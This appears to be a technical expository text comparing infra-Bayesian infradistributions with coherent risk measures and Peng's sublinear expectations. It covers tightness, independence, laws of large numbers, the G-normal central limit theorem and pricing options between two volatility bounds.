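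The remaining step is to show that continuity from above implies tightness. On the real line, let fₙ be 0 between −n and n, rise to 1 at distance n + 1 from 0, and equal 1 beyond that. These losses decrease to 0, so continuity from above implies that Ê(fₙ) tends to 0. Since Ê(fₙ) is at least the largest probability that any distribution in C puts beyond distance n + 1, C is tight. In a general Polish space a closed ball need not be compact, so Delbaen covers the space with small balls around a countable dense set of points and uses functions equal to 1 outside the first n balls. For each radius, finitely many balls then hold nearly all the probability under every distribution in C, which is enough for tightness.

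By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of distributions is tight exactly when it lies inside a compact set of distributions. A credal set is closed, so if it is tight, it is compact, and some distribution in it attains the lowest expected value.

As a result, no infradistribution represents complete ignorance about a natural number, although the worst case over the natural numbers is a coherent risk measure with the Fatou property. An infradistribution can represent complete ignorance about an infinite sequence of bits, because the space of such sequences is compact, so every set of distributions on it is tight. An infradistribution can therefore also represent Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0.

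### The entropic measure on the real line

The conditions differ once distributions carry penalties. Delbaen proves that Ê is continuous from above if and only if, for each number m, the measures with penalty at most m form a compact set. For a cash-additive h with h(0) = 0, distributions with large enough penalties don't affect the value of a bounded payoff. If a payoff f lies between −r and r, then h(f) is at most r, while a distribution μ with penalty α(μ) above 2r gives f a value μ(f) + α(μ) above r, so μ is never the worst case.

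The 2020 definition of an infradistribution is stricter because it requires all the measures in H to lie in one compact set, however large their constants b. In terms of payoffs, a single compact set K has to work for payoffs of every size, with an error that grows no faster than εd.

The entropic measure of a standard normal distribution P fails this test. P assigns probability p ≈ 0.0027 to the region outside the interval from −3 to 3. With θ = 1, lowering a payoff of 0 by M in that region reduces its value from 0 to −log(1 − p + pe^M). A continuous payoff that drops steeply at the ends of the interval has nearly the same value.

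| M | Fall in value | Fall as a share of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.10 | 41% |
| 20 | 14.09 | 70% |
| 100 | 94.09 | 94% |

For large M the fall is about M − log(1/p), so the ratio of the fall to M tends to 1. This also holds for a wider interval, but M must be larger before the ratio gets close to 1. For the interval from −10 to 10, log(1/p) is about 52.5, so lowering the payoff by 1,000 outside it still produces a fall of about 947.

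A normal distribution with variance 1 and mean a has relative entropy a²/2 with respect to P, so its penalty is finite for every a. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no single bounded interval contains most of the mass of every distribution with finite penalty.

The set of measures μ with penalty α(μ) ≤ m is tight. Applying h(f) ≤ μ(f) + α(μ) to the payoff in the table, with M = log(1/p), shows that each such μ puts at most (m + log 2)/log(1/p) of its mass outside the interval. If m = 0.5, at most 2.3 per cent lies outside the interval from −10 to 10.

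Average value at risk passes even the strict test. At level 0.05, its distributions have density at most 20 with respect to P, so each assigns probability at most 20 × 0.0027 = 0.054 to values outside the interval from −3 to 3. Lowering the payoff by any M outside that interval therefore raises the risk by at most 0.054M, and widening the interval makes this factor as small as we like.

| Lower expectation | Ê continuous from below | Ê continuous from above | Compact almost-support as in 2020 |
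|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf on the natural numbers | no | no | no |
| Worst case over the natural numbers | yes | no | no |
| Entropic measure of a normal distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Average value at risk of a normal distribution | yes | yes | yes |

Finance had its own version of the strict condition. Bion-Nadal and Kervarec (2012), in *Risk Measuring Under Model Uncertainty*, call a convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0 uniformly regular if ρ(λf)/λ stays bounded over all λ > 0 for each payoff f, and if ρ(−λfₙ)/λ tends to 0 uniformly in λ whenever fₙ decreases to 0. Dividing by λ and requiring uniformity is what makes large positions count as much as small ones. They show that the smallest coherent risk measure above ρ is then

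ρ_min(f) = sup ρ(λf)/λ over λ > 0,

and that it is continuous in the required sense. Substituting the penalty representation into this formula gives the worst expected loss over all distributions with finite penalty, because α(μ)/λ vanishes as λ grows. So for cash-additive functionals, uniform regularity and the 2020 condition are the same requirement. For the entropic measure of a normal distribution, ρ_min is the largest possible loss anywhere on the real line, which is not continuous from above.

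The Lipschitz condition is strict in a similar way, though about the total mass λ. Every cash-additive h meets it with L = 1, so it excludes no convex risk measure. But take someone who ranks payoffs by expected exponential utility, scaled to fit the normalisation:

h(f) = E[1 − exp(−f)]/(1 − e⁻¹).

This functional is monotone and concave, and it ranks payoffs exactly as the entropic measure with θ = 1 does. But its slope and λ grow without limit as losses grow, so it is not an infradistribution on any space, even a finite one. Delbaen's theorem still covers it, because the theorem only requires λ to be bounded among measures with bounded penalty. This follows from the other axioms, since a measure's total mass is at most its penalty plus Ê(1).

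### The revised definition

Appel later replaced compact almost-support with a weaker condition, and the entropic measure of a normal distribution satisfies it.

The revision began when Appel noticed that the lim inf functional on the natural numbers is monotone, concave and Lipschitz but does not come from any set of a-measures. Appel traced the problem to the proof of the 2020 duality theorem, which used the wrong topology on payoffs. The 2020 definition still excludes lim inf, because it requires compact almost-support. An argument from Dini's theorem, much like the one for credal sets, shows that compact almost-support and the Lipschitz condition together make Ê continuous from above. Delbaen's theorem then implies that the five 2020 conditions guarantee a set of a-measures, even though the original proof was faulty.

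The revised definition requires h to be continuous in what Appel calls the strict topology. Payoffs converge in this topology when they have a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set. Appel proves that, for monotone concave functionals with L = 1 and h(0) ≥ 0, this continuity is equivalent to a version of compact almost-support in which K may depend on the size of the payoffs. In this version, for every ε and r there is a compact set K such that any two payoffs between −r and r that agree on K have values within ε of each other. In set form, the minimal points with b below any given bound must lie in a compact set, which is Delbaen's condition on bounded penalties.

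For the entropic measure with θ = 1, two payoffs between −r and r that agree on K differ in value by at most e^(2r) times the probability of the outcomes outside K. For payoffs between −10 and 10, taking K to be the interval from −7 to 7 is enough to keep the difference within ε = 0.01.

Nendel has the same result for convex monotone functionals, under the name "mixed topology". Ê is continuous from above exactly when, for every r and ε, there are a compact set K and a constant M with

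|Ê(f) − Ê(g)| ≤ M sup |f − g| over K, plus ε,

for all f and g between −r and r. If f and g agree on K, the first term disappears and the revised condition remains. Nendel also settles a point that worried Appel, who suspected that a functional could respect every convergent sequence in this topology without being continuous. For monotone functionals this can't happen.

In 2015, Cheridito and colleagues already let the compact sets vary with the size of the loss. One of their sufficient conditions requires, for each M, compact sets Kₙ such that a loss of M outside Kₙ becomes negligible as n grows. They describe the condition's cash-additive form as slightly weaker than a tightness condition in Föllmer and Schied's work. Appel wrote that the dependence on a bound would have looked like an unmotivated hack in 2020.

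The revision also drops the requirement h(1) = 1, and Appel calls the resulting objects inframeasures. They correspond more closely to financial risk measures than infradistributions did. Since L = 1 is equivalent to cash-subadditivity, the inframeasures with finite values are, without rescaling, exactly the functionals −R for cash-subadditive risk measures R that satisfy R(0) ≤ 0 and the continuity condition. The match for convex risk measures also extends from finite spaces to Polish spaces, where the C-additive inframeasures with h(0) = 0 are the functionals −ρ for convex risk measures ρ with ρ(0) = 0 whose Ê is continuous from above.

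### Which payoffs to allow

All these conditions depend on which payoffs h is defined on. Suppose someone tosses a coin infinitely often and knows only that its bias, the probability of heads, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The credal set consists of the distribution for each fixed bias in that range and all mixtures of these distributions.

No probability P can serve as the reference for this set. If the bias is p, then by the law of large numbers the frequency of heads tends to p with probability 1. Each such event would need positive probability under P, but uncountably many disjoint events cannot all have positive probability. So treating payoffs as equal when they differ only on an event of P-probability zero, as Delbaen did in 2000, excludes even this simple hypothesis, but it allows bets on any measurable event and requires only the Fatou property.

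Dropping P while still allowing all bounded measurable payoffs is awkward, as Nendel explains. Continuity from below is no longer enough, since a coherent risk measure can have it without having any countably additive distribution in its set. Continuity from above is too strong, because it implies that a reference probability exists.

Continuity from above fails in the coin example. Choose distinct biases p₁, p₂, … between 0.4 and 0.6, and let Aₙ be the event that the frequency of heads tends to one of pₙ, pₙ₊₁, and so on. No sequence of tosses belongs to all these events, so the loss that is 1 on Aₙ and 0 elsewhere decreases to 0 as n grows. But Aₙ has probability 1 under the bias pₙ, so the worst expected loss is always 1. The same credal set is tight, so continuity from above still holds for continuous payoffs.

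Appel and Kosoy considered measurable payoffs, which would let an agent update on any measurable event, but decided against them because they would readmit finitely additive measures. Since payoffs must be continuous, a bet on an event is allowed only if the payoff doesn't jump at the event's boundary, which rules out a bet that x > 0 on the real line. The restriction matters little for sequences of bits, because a bet on finitely many bits is always continuous and an agent only observes finitely many.

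Cohen (2018), in *Quasi-sure analysis, aggregation and dual representations of sublinear expectations in general spaces*, finds the restriction unsatisfying because it excludes events that have well-defined probabilities in the classical theory. He also notes that the restriction avoids the problem of having no reference probability. Bion-Nadal and Kervarec had shown that, for the continuous payoffs they consider, a single distribution is enough to identify which payoffs are negligible under the whole set of distributions.

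For the coin, if a continuous non-negative loss has expected value zero under a weighted average of the distributions with rational bias, it has expected value zero under every rational bias and hence, by continuity, under every bias. This does not extend to all measurable events, because the average gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency tends to √2/3 ≈ 0.471, which has probability 1 if that is the bias.

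Cohen keeps measurable payoffs and restricts the set of distributions. Roughly, a family of distributions concentrated on disjoint events must determine which events are negligible. The set of all point masses on a square satisfies this condition, but adding the uniform distribution on the square makes the condition fail, even though it doesn't change the worst expected loss of any payoff. This is a problem for credal sets in particular, because a closed convex set that contains all the point masses also contains the uniform distribution.

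The last choice is whether to allow all bounded payoffs or only those from 0 to 1. A supervisor who adds cash to positions needs the unrestricted range, but an agent whose utility lies between 0 and 1 doesn't. The counterexample needed losses of unlimited size, so the restricted range rules it out, and the entropic measure of a normal distribution then passes even the 2020 test. Its worst-case distribution has a density relative to the normal that is proportional to exp(−θf), and this density is at most e^θ when f lies between 0 and 1. For θ = 1, lowering such a payoff by d outside the interval from −3 to 3 therefore changes the measure by at most 0.0073d.

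Appel and Kosoy dropped the narrower range of payoffs in 2020, mainly because suprema, products and distances between infradistributions behaved badly. Some of that difficulty remains after the revision. Appel proves that the inframeasures for all bounded payoffs on a Polish space themselves form a Polish space, but proves this for payoffs from 0 to 1 only in the cohomogeneous case.

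## What do independence and repeated sampling mean when probabilities are uncertain?

Someone tosses a coin twice and knows only that the probability of heads on each toss lies between 0.375 and 0.625. A ticket pays 1 if the two tosses land the same way. Its lower expectation depends on which relationships between the tosses are allowed.

If both tosses have the same unknown probability p of heads, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5. If each toss has its own probability, fixed in advance, a match is least likely when one probability is 0.375 and the other is 0.625. The tosses then match with probability 2 × 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.469. If the second probability may also depend on how the first toss landed, heads can have probability 0.375 after heads and 0.625 after tails. The ticket is then worth only 0.375.

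Peng's definition of independence gives the last answer, 0.375. He calls Y independent of X if, for every payoff φ(x, y),

Ê[φ(X, Y)] = Ê[ψ(X)], where ψ(x) = Ê[φ(x, Y)].

So we hold X fixed at x, take the upper expectation over Y, and then take the upper expectation of the result over X. The outcome of X doesn't change the set of distributions Y may have, but it can change which of them Y has, so X and Y may be dependent in the ordinary sense.

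*Sublinear expectation structure under countable state space* (2024) compares this definition with ordinary independence under each distribution in the set and finds that the two agree for some payoffs. For example, a ticket that pays 1 for two heads is worth 0.375² ≈ 0.141 under all three assumptions about the coin, because the worst case is a low probability of heads on both tosses.

### The infra-Bayesian direct product

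Appel and Kosoy combine an infradistribution h₁ over x with an infradistribution h₂ over y in what they call the direct product:

(h₁ × h₂)(f) = h₁(x ↦ h₂(y ↦ f(x, y))).

Here x ↦ … means "the function that sends x to …". Substituting Ê(f) = −h(−f) into this formula gives Peng's, because the minus signs between the inner and outer expectations cancel. So for crisp infradistributions, "y is independent of x" and "the joint belief is the direct product" are the same statement.

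Peng wrote in 2010 that his notion of independence seemed to be new, so this part of infra-Bayesianism has a precedent at least ten years older. The precedent also extends beyond the crisp case, because his definition requires only that Ê is monotone and preserves constants, and every C-additive infradistribution does both.

### Why the order matters

Under ordinary probability, if Y is independent of X, then X is independent of Y. Peng shows that this fails for sublinear expectations by comparing the expectation of the payoff XY² when Y is independent of X with its expectation when X is independent of Y.

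Let X and Y each equal s or −s with equal probability, where s is unknown but is either 1 or 2, and may differ between X and Y. Both have mean zero whatever s is, but the mean of the square is 1 or 4. Suppose first that Y is independent of X. Given X = x, the upper expectation of xY² is 4x if x is positive and x if x is negative, because a negative x makes xY² largest when Y² is smallest. Since X is equally likely to be s or −s, we average 4s and −s to get 1.5s. This is largest at s = 2, so the upper expectation of XY² is 3.

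Now suppose X is independent of Y. Once Y has a value y, the payoff is y²X, and its expected value is zero whichever s applies to X, so the upper expectation of XY² is 0.

We can imagine that an opponent, whom infra-Bayesian writers call Murphy, chooses s. If X comes first, the opponent can see its sign before choosing the size of Y. The opponent chooses s = 2 for X, then s = 2 for Y if X was positive and s = 1 if it was negative, so XY² is equally likely to be 8 or −2. If Y comes first, the opponent can only choose the size of X, which is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Peng notes that Y is often independent of X in his sense when Y happens after X.

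Appel and Kosoy prove that the direct product is associative and note that, for the same reason, it isn't commutative. The order of experiments in a long sequence can therefore affect the result, but how they are grouped doesn't.

### Kernels and marginals

In general, the possible distributions of y may themselves depend on x. An infrakernel K assigns an infradistribution K(x) over y to each x. Appel and Kosoy require the K(x) to share a Lipschitz constant, to vary continuously with x, and to have common compact almost-supports as long as x stays in a compact set. They define the semidirect product of h and K as

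(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

The direct product is the special case where K(x) is the same for every x. To see a case where K(x) depends on x, suppose a fair coin decides which of two other coins someone tosses next. If it lands heads, the next coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it lands tails, that probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. A ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads has a worst-case expected value of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

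The second stage can't change the belief about x if every K(x) is C-additive, but otherwise it can. For example, let h be a fair coin and let every K(x) be the functional min(μ(f), 1) for some distribution μ. A payoff of 2 on heads and 0 on tails, regardless of y, is worth 1 under h. The semidirect product first applies K(x) to the constants 2 and 0, which gives 1 and 0, so the payoff is worth only 0.5.

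C-additivity is also necessary to recover every possible h from the semidirect product. Suppose h is certain of a particular x. A constant payoff c is then worth c under h and K(x)(c) under the semidirect product, so K(x)(c) must equal c. For a direct product, recovering the belief about y requires h₁ to be C-additive too, because when a payoff f depends only on y, h₁ is applied to the constant h₂(f). Peng's expectations preserve constants by definition, so these problems don't arise in his theory.

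### The law of large numbers

Let X₁, X₂, … be random variables with the same upper expectations, each independent of those before it. Researchers in the older theory of imprecise probabilities also proved results about such sequences, for instance when earlier observations don't change the lower and upper expectations of later ones. In *Weak and Strong Laws of Large Numbers for Coherent Lower Previsions*, De Cooman and Miranda derived laws of large numbers from Walley's coherence, under assumptions they called surprisingly weak.

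In Peng's version, the lower mean is −Ê(−X₁), the upper mean is Ê(X₁), and Mₙ is the average of the first n variables. For every continuous φ that grows no faster than linearly,

Ê[φ(Mₙ)] → the maximum of φ(m) over all m from the lower mean to the upper mean.

The lower expectation of φ(Mₙ) tends to the minimum of φ over the same interval. In infra-Bayesian terms, the limit is a sharp infradistribution, which means the opponent can choose any point in the interval but none outside it. When the lower and upper means are equal, the interval is a single point and the theorem becomes the usual weak law.

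Hu, Li and Li (2021) give a short proof in *A note on the convergence rate of Peng's law of large numbers*. Take any distribution P in the set for the whole sequence. Under P, the expected value of each observation given the past lies between the lower and upper means, so the average of these n conditional expectations does too. The differences between the observations and their conditional expectations have mean zero given the past, so they are uncorrelated and mostly cancel. Hence Mₙ is close to some point between the lower and upper means, and Ê[φ(Mₙ)] can't be much above the maximum of φ on that interval.

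For the other direction, suppose φ has its maximum at m*. The opponent can mix a distribution with the upper mean and one with the lower mean to get mean m*, then draw every observation from that mixture, independently in the ordinary sense. Mₙ then converges to m*.

The proof also gives an error bound. If φ never changes by more than its argument does, the error after n observations is at most σ/√n, where σ² is the upper variance, the smallest value of Ê[(X₁ − m)²] over all m in the interval. For the coin, σ = 0.5, so the error after 10,000 tosses is at most 0.005. Song had earlier proved a bound of the same order without identifying the constant. Hu and colleagues also cover variables with infinite variance, provided that Ê[|X₁|^(1 + a)] is finite for some a between 0 and 1. The error is then of order n^(−a/(1 + a)), or 1/∛n when a = 0.5.

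### What an observer sees

The theorem doesn't imply that the average converges in the single sequence an observer sees. Suppose the opponent gives heads probability 0.375 for the first 10 tosses, 0.625 up to the 100th, 0.375 up to the 1,000th, and so on. The share of heads then keeps swinging between about 0.40 and 0.60.

The weak law gives the same limit for this coin as for one with a single unknown bias in the same range. If the bias is fixed at p, Mₙ converges to p, so the upper expectation of φ(Mₙ) again tends to the maximum of φ over the interval. The two coins differ on bets that compare two stretches of tosses. With a fixed bias, the share of heads in the first million tosses minus the share in the second million is almost certainly close to 0, but under Peng's independence the upper expectation of this difference is 0.25.

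Strong laws describe single sequences. *Strong laws of large numbers for sub-linear expectations* (2010) proves that, with lower probability 1 (probability 1 under every distribution in the set), every limit point of Mₙ lies between the lower and upper means. A limit point is a value that Mₙ comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

*A Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (Song, 2022) proves that, for each value m in the interval, some distribution in the set makes Mₙ converge to m with probability 1. The proof assumes that the set is compact and that the variables satisfy a condition slightly stronger than having a finite mean. The coin meets both conditions. At each step, Song's construction uses the upper mean if the average of the means so far is at or below m, and the lower mean otherwise. After n steps, this average differs from m by at most the width of the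 interval divided by n.

The limit can even depend on the first few observations. For example, the opponent can make the long-run share of heads 0.625 if the first toss lands heads and 0.375 if it lands tails. Under ordinary independence, no finite number of observations can affect the limit.

*The Limit Points of the Strong Law of Large Numbers* (Zhang, 2023) shows that the limit points fill the whole interval with upper probability 1. Upper probability 1 is much weaker than certainty. For example, Mₙ converges to 0.4 with upper probability 1 and to 0.6 with upper probability 1, although it can't do both. It also follows that Mₙ converges with upper probability 1 and lower probability 0.

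An observer can therefore find evidence against an interval but can't confirm its width. If the share of heads stays near 0.7 for long enough, the probability of heads was not between 0.375 and 0.625 throughout. A share that settles at 0.45 fits both the whole interval and an ordinary coin with a bias of 0.45. The agent also never narrows the interval for the next toss, because independence rules this out by definition. To learn the interval, an agent has to start with several candidate intervals as separate hypotheses.

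In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) begin with the data instead. They want to extend standard probability theory to phenomena whose relative frequencies never stabilise.

Mathematicians are still weakening the assumptions. *Strong law of large numbers for m-dependent and stationary random variables* (2024) extends the strong law to some sequences that are not independent. *Marcinkiewicz-type laws of large numbers for pseudo-independent random variables under sublinear expectations* (2025) replaces Peng's independence with a notion that Guo and Li modelled on a property of ordinary independence. Kozlov's *On the Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (2026) uses a weaker integrability condition than an earlier theorem by Hu. Infradistributions evaluate only bounded payoffs, which already have all the finite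 moments these theorems require.

### The central limit theorem

Now suppose that the mean is certain but the variance is not, as with the variables that equal ±1 or ±2. Let Ê(X₁) = Ê(−X₁) = 0, and write v = −Ê(−X₁²) for the lower variance and V = Ê(X₁²) for the upper variance, so v = 1 and V = 4 in the example. Let Sₙ be the sum of n such variables. By Peng's central limit theorem, Ê[φ(Sₙ/√n)] tends to Ê[φ(Z)] for every continuous φ that grows no faster than linearly, where Z has what he calls a G-normal distribution.

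If Z and Z′ are independent copies of an ordinary normal variable with mean zero, then aZ + bZ′ has the same distribution as √(a² + b²) Z for all a, b ≥ 0. Peng makes this property the definition of a G-normal variable, with his own notion of an independent copy. To calculate with it, let u(t, x) = Ê[φ(x + √t Z)]. By the definition, going from time t to t + δ amounts to adding a small independent fluctuation √δ Z′:

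u(t + δ, x) = Ê[u(t, x + √δ Z′)].

Expand the right-hand side in powers of √δ. The first-order term contributes nothing, because the mean of Z′ is zero for certain. The second-order term is the upper expectation of ½δu_xx Z′², where u_xx is the second derivative of u in x. If u_xx is positive, the upper expectation uses the largest variance V, and if u_xx is negative, it uses the smallest variance v. In the limit of small δ this gives

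∂u/∂t = G(u_xx), with G(a) = ½Va for a ≥ 0 and G(a) = ½va for a < 0,

starting from u(0, x) = φ(x). The value we want is u(1, 0). When v = V, this is the ordinary heat equation, whose solution averages φ over a normal distribution.

The equation simplifies if φ is convex. For every fixed value z of Z, the function φ(x + √t z) is then convex in x, and an upper expectation of convex functions is also convex. So u_xx is never negative, the variance is always V, and Ê[φ(Z)] is the expected value of φ under an ordinary normal distribution with variance V. Intuitively, spreading out the result never lowers the average of a convex payoff, so the opponent gains nothing from a smaller variance. If φ is concave, spreading out the result never raises the average, so the opponent can always use the smallest variance, v.

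For other payoffs, the opponent gains by changing the variance as sampling proceeds. *Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio with Distributional Uncertainty and Signal Variety* (2026), which applies the theory to detecting radio signals, warns against interpreting the G-normal distribution as a normal distribution with an uncertain variance. *Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables* (2026) likewise points out that a G-normal variable has no single probability law and covers infinitely many volatility scenarios.

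Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the final sum is positive. Under any normal distribution with mean zero it is worth 0.5. But the opponent can choose steps of ±2 while the running sum is below zero, to get out quickly, and steps of ±1 while it is above, to stay there. Every step is still a fair bet. To find the value of the ticket, write N for the standard normal distribution function and a for the value of u at x = 0. The solution of the equation is

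u(t, x) = 2aN(x/(2√t)) for x ≤ 0, and u(t, x) = 1 − 2(1 − a)N(−x/√t) for x > 0.

The highest probability of a positive final sum that the opponent can achieve is a function of the current sum. This function is convex below zero, where the variance is 4, and concave above zero, where the variance is 1. If a is its value at zero, the slopes match there when a/2 = 1 − a, so a = 2/3. Starting from zero, the opponent can therefore make the final sum positive with probability close to two thirds.

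The table compares the G-normal distribution for v = 1 and V = 4 with the highest value that any fixed variance between 1 and 4 gives. The entry for Z³ comes from solving the equation numerically.

| Payoff | Ê under the G-normal distribution | Highest value under a normal distribution with fixed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Z² (convex) | 4 | 4 |
| \|Z\| (convex) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| −\|Z\| (concave) | −0.80 | −0.80 |
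| 1 if Z is positive | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Z³ | about 4.0 | 0 |

Peng leaves the proof that Ê(Z³) is positive as an exercise. The earlier payoff XY² explains why it is positive. If Y is independent of X, the only term in (X + Y)³ that contributes to the upper expectation is 3XY², which gives 9. With only two observations, the upper expectation of ((X + Y)/√2)³ is therefore already 9/(√2)³, or about 3.2.

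A significance test that assumes one fixed variance can therefore give the wrong probability that chance alone produces a large result. *A robust and p-hacking-proof significance test under variance uncertainty* (2025) uses Peng's theorem to build a test that allows for a changing variance.

The theorem requires the mean to be known exactly because √n multiplies any uncertainty about it. If the mean could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the mean of the sum divided by √n could be anywhere between −0.1√n and 0.1√n. Peng also proves a combined theorem for sums of Xᵢ/√n + Yᵢ/n, where the Yᵢ may have uncertain means. Dividing by n keeps the contribution of the Yᵢ bounded, and the limit combines a G-normal variable with a point chosen from an interval. *From classical to modern central limit theorems* (2024) surveys these results and a version for rectangular sets of distributions. Rectangularity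 also matters for updating.

### How fast the central limit theorem takes hold

The ordinary central limit theorem has an error of order 1/√n for payoffs with a bounded slope, if the third moment is finite. The error in the G-normal version was harder to estimate, because the G-heat equation has no general explicit solution and the error depends on how smooth its solution is.

*A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1 + log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem* (Song, 2026) gives an error bound within a logarithmic factor of the classical rate, 1/√n. Song's earlier method gave a bound of order n^(−γ/2) for some γ strictly between 0 and 1. Krylov had proved a rate of n^(−1/6), which holds even if the lower variance is zero. Halving the error bound takes 64 times as many observations at Krylov's rate and four times as many at the classical rate. Song's new bound requires a positive lower variance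 and applies only to one-dimensional variables.

The proof replaces the observations by G-normal variables one at a time. The error from each replacement depends on how quickly u_xx can change with x. Song proves that, for a payoff with slope at most 1, this rate is at most 4V/(πv²t), where t is the time remaining. Summing 1/t over the n steps gives the logarithm. The last step, where t reaches zero, needs a separate estimate.

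The constants are large. With m₃ = Ê(|X₁|³), the bound for a payoff with slope at most 1 is

(8Vm₃ log n/(πv²) + 2√V)/√n.

For the variables that equal ±1 or ±2, m₃ = 8 and the bound is about (81.5 log n + 4)/√n. After a million observations the bound is 1.13, which is too large to be useful when Ê|Z| is 1.60. After 100 million it is 0.15. The bound also doesn't apply directly to the ticket on a positive sum, because the ticket's payoff jumps at zero.

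### Limit theorems for infradistributions

The main infra-Bayesian results include no law of large numbers or central limit theorem of this kind. The 2020 posts contain an analogue of Markov's inequality and show that some Markov chains with infradistributions as transition rules settle into a stationary infradistribution. Later work measures learning by regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Examples are *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

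The theorems apply directly to crisp infradistributions, because repeated direct products are sequences of independent variables in Peng's sense. Suppose an agent with a crisp belief h receives the average of a payoff f over n repetitions and values this average through a continuous function φ. As n grows, the value tends to the minimum of φ on the interval from h(f) to −h(−f). The error bound of Hu and colleagues also applies.

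Without C-additivity, repeating an experiment can distort the value of even a constant payoff. In the bet on Ellsberg's urn with a confidence threshold of 0.75, the scale λ can be as large as 4/3, so a sure loss of 1 is worth −4/3. Under a direct product of ten copies, the same loss is worth −(4/3)¹⁰ ≈ −17.8, although none of the ten experiments affects it. Appel and Kosoy construct products over infinitely many steps when all the kernels are C-additive, but leave open whether that condition is necessary.

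The remaining case is a C-additive infradistribution with penalties. On a finite space, the function Ê(f) = −h(−f) is then, in Peng's terms, a nonlinear expectation dominated by a sublinear one. The sublinear one is the upper expectation over all distributions with finite penalty. *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations* (2025) treats this wider class. The behavior of the penalties in the law of large numbers follows from the definitions.

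Suppose a bet pays 10 times the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Under the entropic valuation with θ = 1, C-additivity implies that the bet is worth n times as much as a ticket that pays 10/n if one toss lands heads.

| Tosses | Value under the entropic measure | Value under the crisp belief from 0.375 to 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 4.875 | 3.75 |
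| 1,000 | 4.988 | 3.75 |

The opponent incurs the penalty again on every toss. Holding the probability of heads at 0.4 lowers the expected payoff by 1 but adds a penalty of 0.020 per toss, or about 2 over 100 tosses and 20 over 1,000.

The same holds for any C-additive infradistribution on a finite space and any continuous function φ of the average payoff. The opponent can't gain more than the range of φ, so the average penalty per toss must tend to zero as n grows. Because the penalty function is convex, the average of the conditional means must then approach the mean of some distribution with zero penalty. The limit is therefore the minimum of φ over the means of the zero-penalty distributions. For the entropic coin, only the fair coin has zero penalty, so in the long run the agent values the share of heads as if it were certain the coin is fair.

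## What is G-expectation, and is it an infradistribution?

G-expectation is an upper expectation for random quantities that change continuously in time. Peng built it on the G-normal distribution. A trader who knows only an upper and a lower bound on the volatility can use G-expectation to value a payoff that depends on a whole path, such as a year of stock prices. For bounded continuous payoffs, the corresponding lower expectation is a crisp infradistribution on the space of paths.

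### Pricing an option between two volatilities

A call option with a strike price of 100 pays the amount by which a stock's price exceeds 100 at the end of the year, or nothing if the price is lower. Suppose the price is 100 now, the interest rate is zero, and the price change over the year is normally distributed with mean zero. We call the standard deviation of this change the volatility. The expected payoff is then about 0.399 times the volatility, or 3.99 for a volatility of 10 and 7.98 for a volatility of 20.

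Marco Avellaneda, Arnon Levy and Antonio Parás introduced the uncertain volatility model in 1995 for traders who don't know the future volatility, and Terry Lyons studied the same problem that year. In the model, volatility can change at any moment and depend on the price path so far, but it stays between a lower bound σ̲ and an upper bound σ̄. An option's seller wants to know the smallest amount of money that covers the option in every such scenario. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues, 2026) explains why this amount equals the highest expected payoff over all the scenarios.

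Let u(t, x) be that highest expected payoff when the price is x and time t remains. It satisfies the same equation as in Peng's central limit theorem,

∂u/∂t = G(u_xx), with G(a) = ½(σ̄²a⁺ − σ̲²a⁻),

where a⁺ is the larger of a and 0, a⁻ is the larger of −a and 0, and u(0, x) is the payoff. The worst volatility for the seller is therefore σ̄ wherever u is convex in the price and σ̲ wherever it is concave. Traders usually measure volatility as a percentage of the price, which puts a factor x² in front of u_xx and gives the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation. *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications* proves that the seller's price is the only solution of that equation with at most linear growth.

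To see why u is enough money, suppose the seller charges u and always holds u_x shares. Over a short time dt, the price moves by dx with some volatility σ, and Itô's formula says that u changes by

u_x dx + ½σ²u_xx dt − G(u_xx) dt.

The shares earn u_x dx, so the seller keeps a surplus of (G(u_xx) − ½σ²u_xx) dt. This is never negative, because G(u_xx) is the largest value of ½σ²u_xx for volatilities between the bounds. A lower price would not be enough, since trading gains average at most zero in every scenario and some scenarios have an expected payoff as close to u as we like.

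A call has a convex payoff, so the seller's price uses the upper volatility throughout, and a cautious buyer's price uses the lower one. *Backward stochastic differential equations under super linear G-expectation and associated Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2010) gives this result for convex payoffs in general. With volatility bounds of 10 and 20, the seller's price is 7.98 and the buyer's is 3.99.

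### A spread that makes the volatility switch

A trader can build a call spread by buying a call with a strike of 90 and selling one with a strike of 110. The payoff is 0 below 90, rises to 20 at 110 and stays there. If the volatility is constant, the spread is worth exactly 10 at any level of volatility, because the payoff is symmetric around the starting price of 100.

But the payoff is convex at 90 and concave at 110, so the worst volatility changes with the price. The equation has an exact solution in this case. The worst case for the seller is a volatility of 20 when the price is below 103.33 and 10 when it is above. Dividing the distance from 103.33 to each strike by the volatility on that side gives 13.33/20 and 6.67/10, which are equal. The slope u_x starts at 1 between the strikes and 0 outside them, so with distances scaled this way it spreads out identically on both sides and always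 has its maximum at 103.33. Hence u stays convex below that price and concave above it.

At 103.33 the spread is always worth 13.33. With a year remaining, the slope at a price x between 100 and 103.33 is

N(2/3 − z) + N(2/3 + z) − 1, where z = (103.33 − x)/20

and N is the standard normal distribution function. The slope averages 0.493 over this range, so the seller's price at 100 is 13.33 − 3.33 × 0.493 = 11.69. By symmetry, the buyer's price is 8.31.

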